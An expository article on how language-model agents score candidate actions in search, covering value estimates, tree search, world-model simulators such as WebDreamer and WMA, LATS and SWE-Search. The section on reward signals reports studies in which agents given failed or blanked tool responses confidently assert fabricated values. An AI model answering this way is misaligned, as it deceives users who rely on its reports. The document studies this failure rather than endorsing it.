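# Predicted and executed action values in search by language-model agents, and the uses and errors of hindsight credit

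## How an agent searches over actions, and what a value estimate is

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as calling a search engine, clicking a link or submitting an answer, and reading what comes back. The simplest agents carry out whatever action the model writes first. An agent that searches scores several candidate actions from the same point before committing to one. The score estimates how likely the task is to end well if the agent takes that action. It can be based on a guess at what the action would return, on what the action did return, or on how the whole attempt turned out. Scoring actions by the final outcome is studied as credit assignment, the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame. Most research on this problem concerns training, where scores change the model's parameters, and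 much less concerns search, where scores only guide the agent's current choice.

### The agent loop and its single reward

Every such agent runs a loop. It starts with the task, picks an action, receives an observation from its environment (the tools, websites or files it works on), adds both to its record, and picks the next action in light of the longer record. *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method on which many later agents build, supplies the model with all earlier observations and actions as context. It also lets the model write "thoughts", notes that go into the context without touching the environment. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, write one turn of a research agent like this:

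aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here sₜ is the history at turn t, and π is the policy from which the agent draws its action aₜ. E is the actual execution of the action, oₜ is the executed result, and ⊕ means appending. A run is the complete sequence from the task until the agent submits an answer or exhausts its budget. The run then receives a terminal reward, which in Seer's question-answering tasks is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong answer or none.

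The history sₜ is only the agent's view of the situation. It would not show, for example, that a web shop had sold out of an item since the agent last looked. For this reason, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats agent tasks as partially observed. The history is enough to define values, but two runs with identical text can have environments in different states, which matters a great deal when someone wants to go back and try a different action.

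An agent receives a terminal reward only once, at the end of a run, however long the run was. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a basic bottleneck in training agents, because intermediate actions get no timely feedback. Zhang puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. The survey cites one setup on SWE-bench, a test set of software-repair problems, in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information about those 64 decisions. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, then dozens of sensible ones, and the run fails, a method that spreads the final score evenly penalizes every call equally. When a run succeeds, the same method rewards its mistakes along with its good decisions.

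A searching agent must estimate the value of each candidate action at, say, turn 3 before turn 4 has happened. This is harder than estimating values in training, which can average over many runs.

### Policy, state value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, has standard names for the numbers in question. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The state value V(s) is the expected terminal reward from situation s if the agent continues with its present policy; with rewards of 1 and 0, it is simply the chance of success from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected terminal reward after taking action a in s and then continuing with the present policy. V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action:

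V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the agent does on average in that situation.

Take one situation in which the agent can make call A or call B. It chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Success follows A in 25% of runs and B in 75%. Then Q(s, A) = 0.25, Q(s, B) = 0.75, and

V(s) = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35

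The advantage of A is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, and the advantage of B is 0.75 − 0.35 = +0.40. The two sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, as advantages always do.

In 100 runs from this situation, the agent would on average make call A 80 times and succeed in 20 of those runs. It would make call B 20 times and succeed in 15. Call A is worse, but it accounts for 20 of the 35 successes because the agent makes it so often. Ranking actions by how often they appear in successful runs would therefore put A above B. The hindsight ratio (an action's probability given the outcome, divided by its probability beforehand) corrects this error.

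All of these numbers are specific to one policy. If the agent switched to always making call B, and its behavior after the call stayed the same, V would rise to 0.75. B's advantage would fall to 0 and A's to −0.50, even though neither call had become better or worse.

An agent works with value estimates because it doesn't know its true V and Q. The most direct way to get an estimate is to play runs to the end and average the rewards. This average is unbiased but noisy. Suppose the agent tries each call once and plays both runs out independently. B earns the higher reward with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. A earns the higher reward about 6% of the time, and they tie the remaining 37.5% of the time.

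A value estimator, a model trained or prompted to score situations, gives a number immediately, but that number may not mean the same thing as V. Seer's estimator learns from labels equal to γ^(T−t) times the terminal reward, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 and T − t is the number of turns left. If γ is 0.9, a history five turns before a correct answer gets the label 0.59, and a history one turn before it gets 0.90, though both led to success. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, Seer's scores therefore rank histories by outcome and by closeness to the end, and are not calibrated probabilities of success. A ranking may still be enough to choose between two calls.

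### Tree search in four steps

An agent with two candidate actions and one turn of lookahead could score both and take the higher. Looking further ahead quickly requires much more computation, since five candidates per turn make 3,125 sequences after five turns. Monte Carlo tree search divides limited computation unevenly, favoring branches that have done well so far and branches it has hardly tried. Each node in the tree is a situation, and each edge is an action. The method comes from game-playing programs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that the version language models use has only one player. The search repeats four steps: selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

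Selection walks down from the root, the agent's present situation, to the edge of the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest value of

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the action's value, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited situation s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a there, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The square root is a bonus for neglected actions. It shrinks each time the search tries the action and grows slowly while the search tries others. (An action with no visits would mean dividing by zero, so implementations usually try every action once first.)

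The bonus protects against early bad luck. Suppose A succeeds 25% of the time and B succeeds 75% of the time. The search has tried A eight times and succeeded twice, so its estimate for A is 0.25, which is correct. It has tried B twice and failed both times, which has a one in sixteen chance of happening, so its estimate for B is 0. With c = 1, A's score is 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79 and B's is 0 + 1.07 = 1.07, so the search tries B again. With c below about 0.47, it would stay with A for now.

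Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees") in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* in 2006. UCT treats every node as a separate row of slot machines with unknown payouts. They proved that, for tasks of bounded length, the chance of choosing the wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of passes grows. The proof assumes that the search can sample results and rewards from a faithful model of the task. Search with language models is far from that limit, often using a few dozen passes and scores obtained by prompting a model.

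Expansion adds new actions at the node where selection stopped. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, a system in which the language model proposes several actions (five in most of the tests) and the environment executes each one. Seer instead uses a simulator to predict the results, and makes no real calls during the search.

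Evaluation gives each new node a score. The classical method follows a default policy to the end of the run and uses the reward as the score. After receiving the observation, LATS prompts the language model to score the new situation and combines that score with a measure of how consistently the model proposes the same action. It then continues along the highest-scoring branch until the run ends. Seer uses its estimator's score without continuing the run. One language model can do several of these jobs. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) describes it as a possible policy, value function or world model (another name for a simulator).

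Backup passes the number to every node on the path back to the root. The usual rule is a running mean. If a node has four visits and a mean of 0.5, and the next run through it earns 1, the new mean is (4 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Other backup rules can favour different actions from the same tree. When the budget runs out, the agent commits to one action at the root. In Seer this is the action with the most visits, and in Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm it is the one with the best average.

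The averages in the tree drift away from V as defined above. In the A/B situation, the agent's own policy gives V = 0.35. A search that works well will send more and more of its passes through B, so the mean at the node where the agent chooses between A and B will climb towards 0.75. The mean then reflects what the agent could achieve by choosing well there, which is useful for picking an action but misleading as a forecast of what the agent would do without search.

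Jumping between branches also assumes that the agent can return to an earlier situation. If the situation is only text, the agent can do this by copying the old text back. But it can't unsend an e-mail. The LATS paper lists the need to go back among the method's main limitations.

### Four moments at which to score an action

An agent, or whoever trains it, can score an action from its text alone, after a predicted result, after the executed result, or after the run has ended. Suppose call B asks an archive for a document. In 80% of cases the archive returns the document, and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 20% it returns an error, and the agent succeeds 15% of the time. That agrees with the earlier figure, since 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. An ideal judge, with perfect knowledge of these odds, would score B as follows:

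| Moment | What the judge has | What the judge lacks | Score for call B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | The history and the wording of the call | What the call returns, and everything later | 0.75 |
| Predicted result | The same, plus a simulator's guess at the result | Whether the guess is right, and everything later | 0.90 or 0.15, if the judge trusts the guess |
| Executed result | The history, the call and the real result | Everything later | 0.90 or 0.15 |
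| End of the run | The whole run and its terminal reward | What call A would have led to | 1 or 0 |

A predicted result contains no new information from the environment. The simulator's input is the call (in Seer, the call and a short tool-specific instruction, without the conversation so far), so it can't detect whether the archive is down today. It can add knowledge from its training about what such calls tend to return, which an estimator given only the call might not have or might not use. If the simulator predicts the document but the archive would return an error, a judge that accepts the prediction will score B at 0.90 when the true value is 0.15.

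The executed result removes that error, but it is not a reward. The archive returns a document, not the number 0.90. Unless the run has ended, someone still has to judge what the result is worth for the task, and that judgment may be wrong even when the page is real. Zhou and colleagues note that predicting a response with Seer's simulator does not establish that the response is useful, and the same is true of receiving a real one. LATS offers some evidence of how much the judging matters. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly. Without the model's scores it answered 37% correctly, although it still carried out its actions and read the results. That is a small test on an old model, but a drop of 26 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

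In LATS's programming experiments, the reward that guided the search was a proxy for the final score, even though running a program against tests gives something close to a grade. Each action was a complete program, and the share of tests it passed was used directly as the reward for backup. The language model had written those tests, and the final score was based on the benchmark's own tests.

Once a run ends, its value no longer has to be estimated if the answer can be checked. Benchmarks differ in whether the search has access to that check. In the HotpotQA experiments, the environment reported whether each answer LATS submitted was correct, so the search could stop on success or continue after failure. Seer keeps the correct answers out of its search, so even a candidate that would submit a final answer gets an estimator's score and no terminal reward. Seer's setup is closer to ordinary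 use, where nobody has the correct answer in advance.

Even a true terminal reward is a single sample. A run through B can fail and score 0 even though B was the right choice. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between two uses of the word "reward". In search, a reward guides work on one problem without changing the model, whereas in training it makes lasting changes to the parameters. A failed run through B therefore lowers B's average in one tree for one task when used in search, but in training it can lower the 0.2 itself, for this task and others like it.

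## Scoring an action by its predicted result

An agent can use a model to predict what each candidate action would return, score the predictions, and execute only the action with the best score. A bad tool call does no damage if the agent only predicts its result. But the agent has only predicted results for the actions it rejects, whereas LATS executes every candidate.

### One cycle of planning by prediction

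Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a web agent called WebDreamer that chooses each action by the rule

aₜ = argmax over a in Aₜ of score( sim(oₜ, a) ),  then oₜ₊₁ = execute(aₜ)

Here oₜ is the page the agent sees now, Aₜ is its set of candidate actions, sim is the simulator and score is the value estimator. Argmax returns the candidate with the highest score. In this scheme, which control engineers call model predictive control, the agent plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the actual result.

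In WebDreamer, a language model proposes several actions and removes those that look irrelevant. A simulator then writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. To look further ahead, a model proposes a follow-up action on the predicted page, and the simulator predicts again. A language model rates each predicted sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer scores each action by averaging the ratings over several sequences. The agent executes the highest-scoring action and repeats the process from the real page, so an error in the simulator's prediction of that page affects only one choice.

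Gu and colleagues give an example with three candidate actions: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. Clicking "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8. Like Seer's scores, this number is used to rank the candidates and is not a probability of success.

To test whether the simulator was needed, Gu and colleagues also removed it and had the same judge rate the actions directly. The agent still did slightly better than one that carried out its first idea, but fell well short of the full WebDreamer. The predictions apparently helped the judge even though they brought no new information from the environment.

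Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, measured how much a perfect simulator could help. They asked language models to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the true result of every action, so it would still choose wrongly about a quarter of the time with perfect predictions. The models were worse at predicting results than at choosing actions. Four leading models of 2024 averaged about 55% when picking the true next page from two similar ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

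### Where the predictions come from

The simplest design prompts the agent's own language model to simulate the result of an action and judge it. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) introduced RAP, which does this within a tree search. WebDreamer did it for websites with GPT-4o. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of websites, an agent without lookahead completed 41. WebDreamer completed 55 (54 according to a second table in the paper), and a tree search that carried out its actions on the sites completed 61. Tree search took between 749 and 972 seconds per task, depending on the site, compared with 179 to 234 for WebDreamer and 68 to 88 without lookahead. Those models are now far behind current ones, so the success rates don't reflect how well current agents perform.

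More recent models also make predictions within their ordinary reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model working on a mail server that predicted a planned change to the routing settings would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it looks up a route. The model changed a different setting instead. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of such predictions from 69.9% to 78.3% on a set of command-line tasks. This design doesn't need a separate simulator, but it doesn't score each candidate, so a search has no values to compare or back up.

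A second design trains a separate model on recorded transitions. Chae and colleagues trained one for their agent, WMA, on about 14,000 recorded steps from WebArena, another set of self-hosted websites. Each record held the task, the action, and the pages before and after it. A page averaged about 4,000 tokens, most of which stayed the same from one step to the next. A program therefore listed the elements that each action had added, deleted or changed, and a language model turned the list into a short description. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict that description.

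WMA's success rate depended on what its simulator was trained to predict. On 200 tasks, WMA succeeded 22% of the time with this simulator and 14.5% with one trained to predict the whole page. It succeeded 18% of the time with no predictions and 17.5% with an untrained, prompted simulator. The smaller differences could be chance in a test of this size, but a poor simulator may well be worse than none. On VisualWebArena, Gu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model brought no gain as WebDreamer's simulator until they trained it on 3.1 million web interactions, after which it came close to GPT-4o.

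The third design gives the agent the simulator as a tool. The agent decides whether to simulate, what to simulate, and how to interpret the result, whereas in the first two designs a fixed program simulates every candidate and picks the one with the highest score.

### WMA compared with search by real interaction

Chae and colleagues compared WMA with Koh and colleagues' tree search on WebArena's 812 tasks. Both agents used GPT-4o and could take at most five actions. Tree search carried out its candidate actions on the site, and to return to an earlier page it had to repeat every action that had led there.

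| | WMA | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Success without choosing among candidates | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Success with choosing among candidates | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Seconds per task | 140.3 | 748.3 |
| Relative cost of model calls | 1 | 6.8 |

Tree search completed about 21 more tasks and took 5.3 times as long. Its underlying agent already scored 2.2 points higher than the other system's. Choosing by executed results added 4.2 points to the first agent's score, and choosing by predicted results added 3.8 to the second's. This suggests that prediction gave most of the benefit of execution, but the test compared two whole systems with different value estimators, so it couldn't isolate the effect of replacing real pages with predicted ones. The tree-search results come from Koh and colleagues' own paper, and differences in hardware or server speed may account for part of the gap in time.

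The cost figure is even weaker evidence, because Chae and colleagues attribute the difference to tree search's model processing images as well as text. An agent that executed its candidate actions but read only text would have cost less.

### When the agent decides whether to simulate

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues studied the tool design in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026). They gave nine vision-language models four kinds of agent task: crossing a grid without falling into holes, navigating a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. At each turn the agent chose an action and whether to apply it to the real environment or to the simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. They tested each model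 without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to simulate before every real action.

| Model | Runs with at least one optional simulation | Success: no simulator | Success: optional | Success: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
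| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they had the option of consulting perfect predictions. The two GPT-5 models gained one or two points, too little to mean much with a single run per task. GPT-5 improved more on the grid, from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%, where looking ahead should help most. On a separate set of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator, GPT-5 never used the simulator.

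Some of the collapse in success under required simulation probably came from having too few turns left for real actions, rather than from using the predictions badly. Qian and colleagues don't explore this explanation. Runs ended after 15 turns, and in their algorithm a simulated step uses up a turn just as a real one does. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulator calls in runs of 14.4 steps, which left it about two real actions.

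Qian and colleagues locate the failures at three stages: deciding what to simulate and when, interpreting the result, and turning it into action. In the agent tasks, the last stage was the main problem, as agents replanned repeatedly or looped without making progress. GPT-4o labeled the causes of failure, and its main label matched a human's in 82% of the 60 cases that people also examined. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be because agents simulate more when a task is hard. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, as WebDreamer's fixed cycle does.

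An experiment with WMA supports that advice. On WebArena's map tasks, the agent alone succeeded 11.6% of the time. Its success rate was 13.4% when it saw the predicted result of its chosen action and could revise the action, and 22.3% when the program predicted and scored the results of several candidate actions and took the best one.

Training can also teach a model when to look ahead. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a model that proposes moves and generates pictures of their results. After supervised training, Agima often imagined a second plan when the first would have worked. The first plan had failed in only 32% of the cases where it imagined a second. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for solving the puzzle, Agima imagined a second plan only when the first had failed.

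### How errors grow with depth

If each predicted step is correct 90% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step prediction is entirely correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a ten-step prediction 35% of the time. Assuming independence is generous, because most simulators use each prediction as the input to the next, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

Let ε be the largest error that a single prediction adds, and L the factor by which one step can magnify an error that is already there. The error after h steps is then at most ε plus L times the error after h − 1 steps. Starting from a real observation, this adds up to

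error after H steps ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε · (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough form of the same bound. With L = 1.5, the bound after five steps is about 13ε. With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 2ε for a run of any length. The second case describes environments where earlier errors stop mattering. For instance, an agent that opens a page by its address gets the same page regardless of the simulator's errors about the previous one.

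In practice, prediction quality declines over more steps. *Imagine to Act* (2026) reports that a simulator of app screens scored 70.71 for quality after one step and 48.84 after ten. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted a false fact into a simulator's description of the situation. A simulator that predicted one step at a time carried the false fact forward, but the effect faded in their own model, which predicts the changes from a whole sequence of actions in one call. At ten steps, their model beat the best alternative that worked from the raw history by 12.3% on ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments.

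WebDreamer did best when it looked only one action ahead. At two and three actions it still beat the agent without lookahead, but by less. Gu and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the model's tendency to propose helpful follow-up actions that weren't available on the predicted page. Every candidate then seemed to lead to a good result, so the scores no longer distinguished between them.

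Replanning from real observations limits the damage from prediction errors, and Agima did much better when it replanned more often. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, it solved 53% of puzzles with four boxes when it saw the real board after every three moves, 40% after every five and 15% after every ten. A version trained to plan moves without imagining the board solved 10%, 2% and none at the same intervals.

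*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents that simulated a whole series of tool calls, settled on a plan and then executed it. The agents used tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside services. The design allowed agents to revise the plan after a failed call, but the tests left this out because it was resource-intensive. On 24 tasks, with the weaker of two planning models, the best simulating agent scored 44.8 out of 100, while a ReAct agent that made real calls throughout scored 36.1. With the stronger planning model, ReAct scored higher, 56.6 to 52.1.

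These overall scores average several marks from a language-model judge. On the mark for fulfilling the task, ReAct scored higher than the simulating agents with both planners, with 46.8 against at most 38.5 for the weaker planner and 66.6 against at most 51.0 for the stronger. The simulating agents scored higher overall because they chose suitable tools and filled in parameters correctly. They also made far fewer real calls (1 to 8 per task with the stronger planner, against about 30 for ReAct), but ReAct saw its errors and could correct them.

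### How a wrong prediction can lead to the right choice

An agent doesn't need five perfect predictions to choose well. It needs the better action to get the higher score. Write each score as Q(s, a) + e(a), where e(a) is the error for that action. The agent prefers call B to call A whenever

Q(s, B) − Q(s, A) > e(A) − e(B)

In the earlier example, B succeeds 75% of the time and A 25%. If the simulator's scores are 0.20 too high for both, B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.45. The agent still picks B, because an error shared by all candidates cancels out when they are compared. If the score is instead 0.30 too high for A and 0.30 too low for B, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, so the agent wrongly picks A.

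Many errors of detail don't change the score. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulators on several text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. In TextWorld, a family of text adventure games, a simulator matched 70.6% of responses. If errors were independent, five consecutive predictions would all match only about 18% of the time. Li and colleagues then had agents play whole games inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real game. The replayed actions won 92% of the time, compared with 99% for agents that played the real game directly. Different wordings can describe the same situation, and these games were easy enough to win despite some mistakes.

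The simulator's accuracy varied widely across the other environments. In ALFWorld it matched 99.9% of responses, but it had received a full description of the starting situation, including things the agent couldn't see. In WebShop it matched 79%, and replayed runs succeeded only two-thirds as often as runs in the real shop. In StableToolBench, which simulates calls to many kinds of online tools, it matched 49%. Agents that do research or office work mostly face situations like those in WebShop and StableToolBench.

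Predictions can also be accurate but so vague that a judge can't tell the results of two actions apart. Chae and colleagues examined 50 flawed predictions from WMA. In 42% of them, the simulator had invented content, such as products that the shop didn't sell. Another 24% were correct but too general, such as a prediction that the user would see a comprehensive layout of order-related functions. Wang and colleagues tested whether predictions changed in the right way when the planned actions changed. Only their own model showed a statistically significant response, while the others showed none or a negative one.

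Predictions are also less useful when something besides the agent can act. When *Train an Imaginative Agent* replaced Agima's imagined pictures with true ones, success in Sokoban rose only from 40% to 43%. In Pacman, where ghosts chase the player, it rose from 37% to 81%. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found a similar limit in the board game Diplomacy, where all players move at once. Choosing among candidate moves by predicted result helped when the simulator had the other players' moves, but hardly helped otherwise.

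Choosing the action with the highest score favors actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose five actions are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, the highest score will be 0.12 too high. With 20 such actions, it will be 0.19 too high. The highest score is therefore a poor forecast of the result, even when the action is a good choice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner that chooses this way can assign high value to runs that would never succeed in reality.

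### Where prediction is worth most

Prediction is most useful when an action can't be undone. A Sokoban push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a web agent can submit an order or buy a nonrefundable plane ticket. The agent then can't try both options and keep the better one. Prediction can also be used to check a single action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, describes agents that simulate their chosen action and carry it out only if the simulator predicts success. This check can be useful even with a mediocre simulator, as long as it catches some disastrous actions and doesn't block too many good ones.

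A second reason to score actions by prediction is that real calls can be slow or charge fees. Comparing k candidates by execution takes k real calls, while comparing them by prediction takes k predictions and one real call. With five candidates, prediction saves time or money if each prediction takes less than 80% of the time or money a real call does. Predictions easily meet that condition when the real call is a machine-learning experiment that runs for hours. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a simulator that reads a program and predicts the output of such an experiment, with a confidence score that helps decide when to run the program for real. In MCP-Cosmos, Ganapavarapu and Patel limited their test to 24 tasks partly because some tools charge after a free allowance. Their simulating agents made fewer real calls but usually used more tokens than ReAct, in the worst case about seven times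 as many, so simulation saves money only if the avoided calls would have cost more than the extra tokens.

In many environments, the agent also cannot undo its actions. Gu and colleagues could run tree search only on VisualWebArena, where a program can reset the site and repeat earlier actions. On live websites, which cannot be reset, they compared WebDreamer only with an agent that had no lookahead, and WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks. A web search, however, is quick, harmless and repeatable, so getting the true result may take no more time or compute than predicting it.

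## Scoring an action after carrying it out

An agent that scores actions by their executed results carries out several candidates, reads what each one returns, and then decides which to build on. The best reason to make the extra calls is that some facts are impossible for any model to predict. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, point out that live readings, current statuses and records in private systems change after a model's training, so the model can get them only through a tool. Their test questions ask for such things as the balance of a particular bank account or a patient's latest hemoglobin value. Even a simulator that can generate a realistic bank balance can't determine the actual balance of that account.

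How useful a real result is depends on what else the agent could do. In the archive example, call B returns the document 80% of the time, and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose the agent can try B and, if the archive returns an error, go back and make call A, which succeeds 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%, only two points higher than if it stayed with B even after an error. If A succeeded 60% of the time, the overall rate would be 84%.

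### How LATS tries, scores and reflects

LATS, which executes every candidate, scores each resulting situation with a weighted sum:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the language model's own score, and SC(s) measures how consistently the model proposed the action, on the theory that actions proposed repeatedly are more often right. The constant λ sets the weight of each score.

When a run fails, LATS passes the terminal reward back up the tree and asks the model to explain what went wrong and suggest a better approach. In later attempts, LATS includes this reflection and the failed run in the prompts the model uses to propose and score actions.

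The LATS experiments date from the GPT-3.5 era, but they include a useful comparison with simply trying again. On HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues gave LATS 50 runs per question, and it reached 63%. The best of 50 separate ReAct runs reached 38%, and the best of 250 reached 42%. LATS without reflections reached 58%, but the difference is five questions in 100 and could be chance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS met every condition of the request in 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 32% for the best of 30 ReAct runs. The reflections in WebShop were often too generic to help.

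### Tree search on real web pages

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used best-first search, a simpler method. The agent keeps a queue of pages to explore and always takes the one with the highest score. To score a page, GPT-4o rates screenshots of the run on the same scale as WebDreamer (1, 0.5 or 0), and the search averages 20 ratings. Four ratings of 1, ten of 0.5 and six of 0 give a score of (4 + 5) / 20 = 0.45.

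The agent then proposes up to five actions from that page. Each action enters the queue with the score of the page it came from, and GPT-4o scores the resulting page only when the agent takes that action from the queue. Koh and colleagues chose this order because scoring every new page immediately would have required returning to earlier pages more often. The search stops after 20 pages, or sooner if a page scores high enough, and the agent commits to the path that led to the highest-scoring page.

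This search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena's 910 tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%. On a subset of 200 tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the scoring:

| How the search scored pages | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| One GPT-4o judgment | 28.5% |
| Average of 20 GPT-4o judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 GPT-4o judgments instead of using one helped more than replacing the average with the true reward. The true reward is 0 for every page where the task is unfinished, however promising the page, so the agent can use it to recognize success but not to choose between unfinished pages. It can use GPT-4o's scores for both, though less reliably.

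### Three signals that papers call "reward"

In this literature, "reward" can mean a tool's status message, a model's judgment of what the tool returned, or the result of a check on the outcome. Suppose the archive returns "status: ok" and a document about a different person with the same name. The status is accurate, but a careless model may rate the document as promising. Only a check of the final answer would expose the mistake, perhaps many calls later.

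A success status shows that the call reached the tool and that the tool reported no fault. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes web services that return the success code "200 OK" with a body that reads "Service under maintenance". Sethi and colleagues measured how Gemini 2.5 Flash handled responses that contained no usable value. When the response was marked as an error, the model never answered dishonestly under their main prompt. When the status was "ok" but the tool had blanked out the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. Across all failure types, nearly all the dishonest answers under that prompt asserted a value that the response didn't support. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident fabrication, and that the agent had typically accepted the bad data when it first appeared. A search that accepts bad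 data this way will give the branch a high score and build on it.

Irrelevant data is harder to catch than missing data. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call seemed to succeed but returned incomplete or unsuitable information without warning. For example, the search function of ChIP-Atlas, a biology database, returns similar matches instead of exact ones. In one test it couldn't distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form, so the agent received real, well-formed data about the wrong one.

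A model's judgment of a real observation can still be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with human experts on runs by web agents. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it labeled successful had failed. Judges have improved since, although the two studies use different measures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 90.9% accuracy on 931 runs by phone agents. The judges in both studies saw finished runs. During a search, a judge must also predict how the run will continue, and overconfidence can distort that prediction.

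A checked outcome proves only that the run passed that check. The check may be too narrow. The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues examined rejected about 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. A program that expects one shop listing, for instance, will reject another that suits the user equally well. The check may also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found incorrect software repairs that passed all of the developers' tests.

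Checks give more consistent results than open-ended judgment. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two model judges labeled the agents' behavior and agreed with a score of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they instead compared the agents' answers with the known truth on the same runs, their agreement was 0.91.

### Scores with explanations in SWE-Search

Software is a good setting for this kind of search because an agent can run the code and undo its own edits. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. The system stores versions of the code in a branching history, so the agent can return to any of them. The agent can run the project's existing tests and write new ones, but it can't see the tests that decide whether the issue is resolved.

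After each action, a language model reads the whole run, including any test results, and writes a score and an explanation. Antoniades and colleagues call the explanation "hindsight feedback". If the search later returns to the previous node, the agent reads this feedback before it tries something else. Without it, the agent often took nearly the same action again. The feedback is used only within the search for one issue, not to train a model.

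SWE-Search chooses where to continue by UCT, with two terms added:

α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d

Here d is the depth of the node, and α, β and γ are constants. The α term encourages the search to try many approaches near the start, and the γ term discourages it from following one branch too far.

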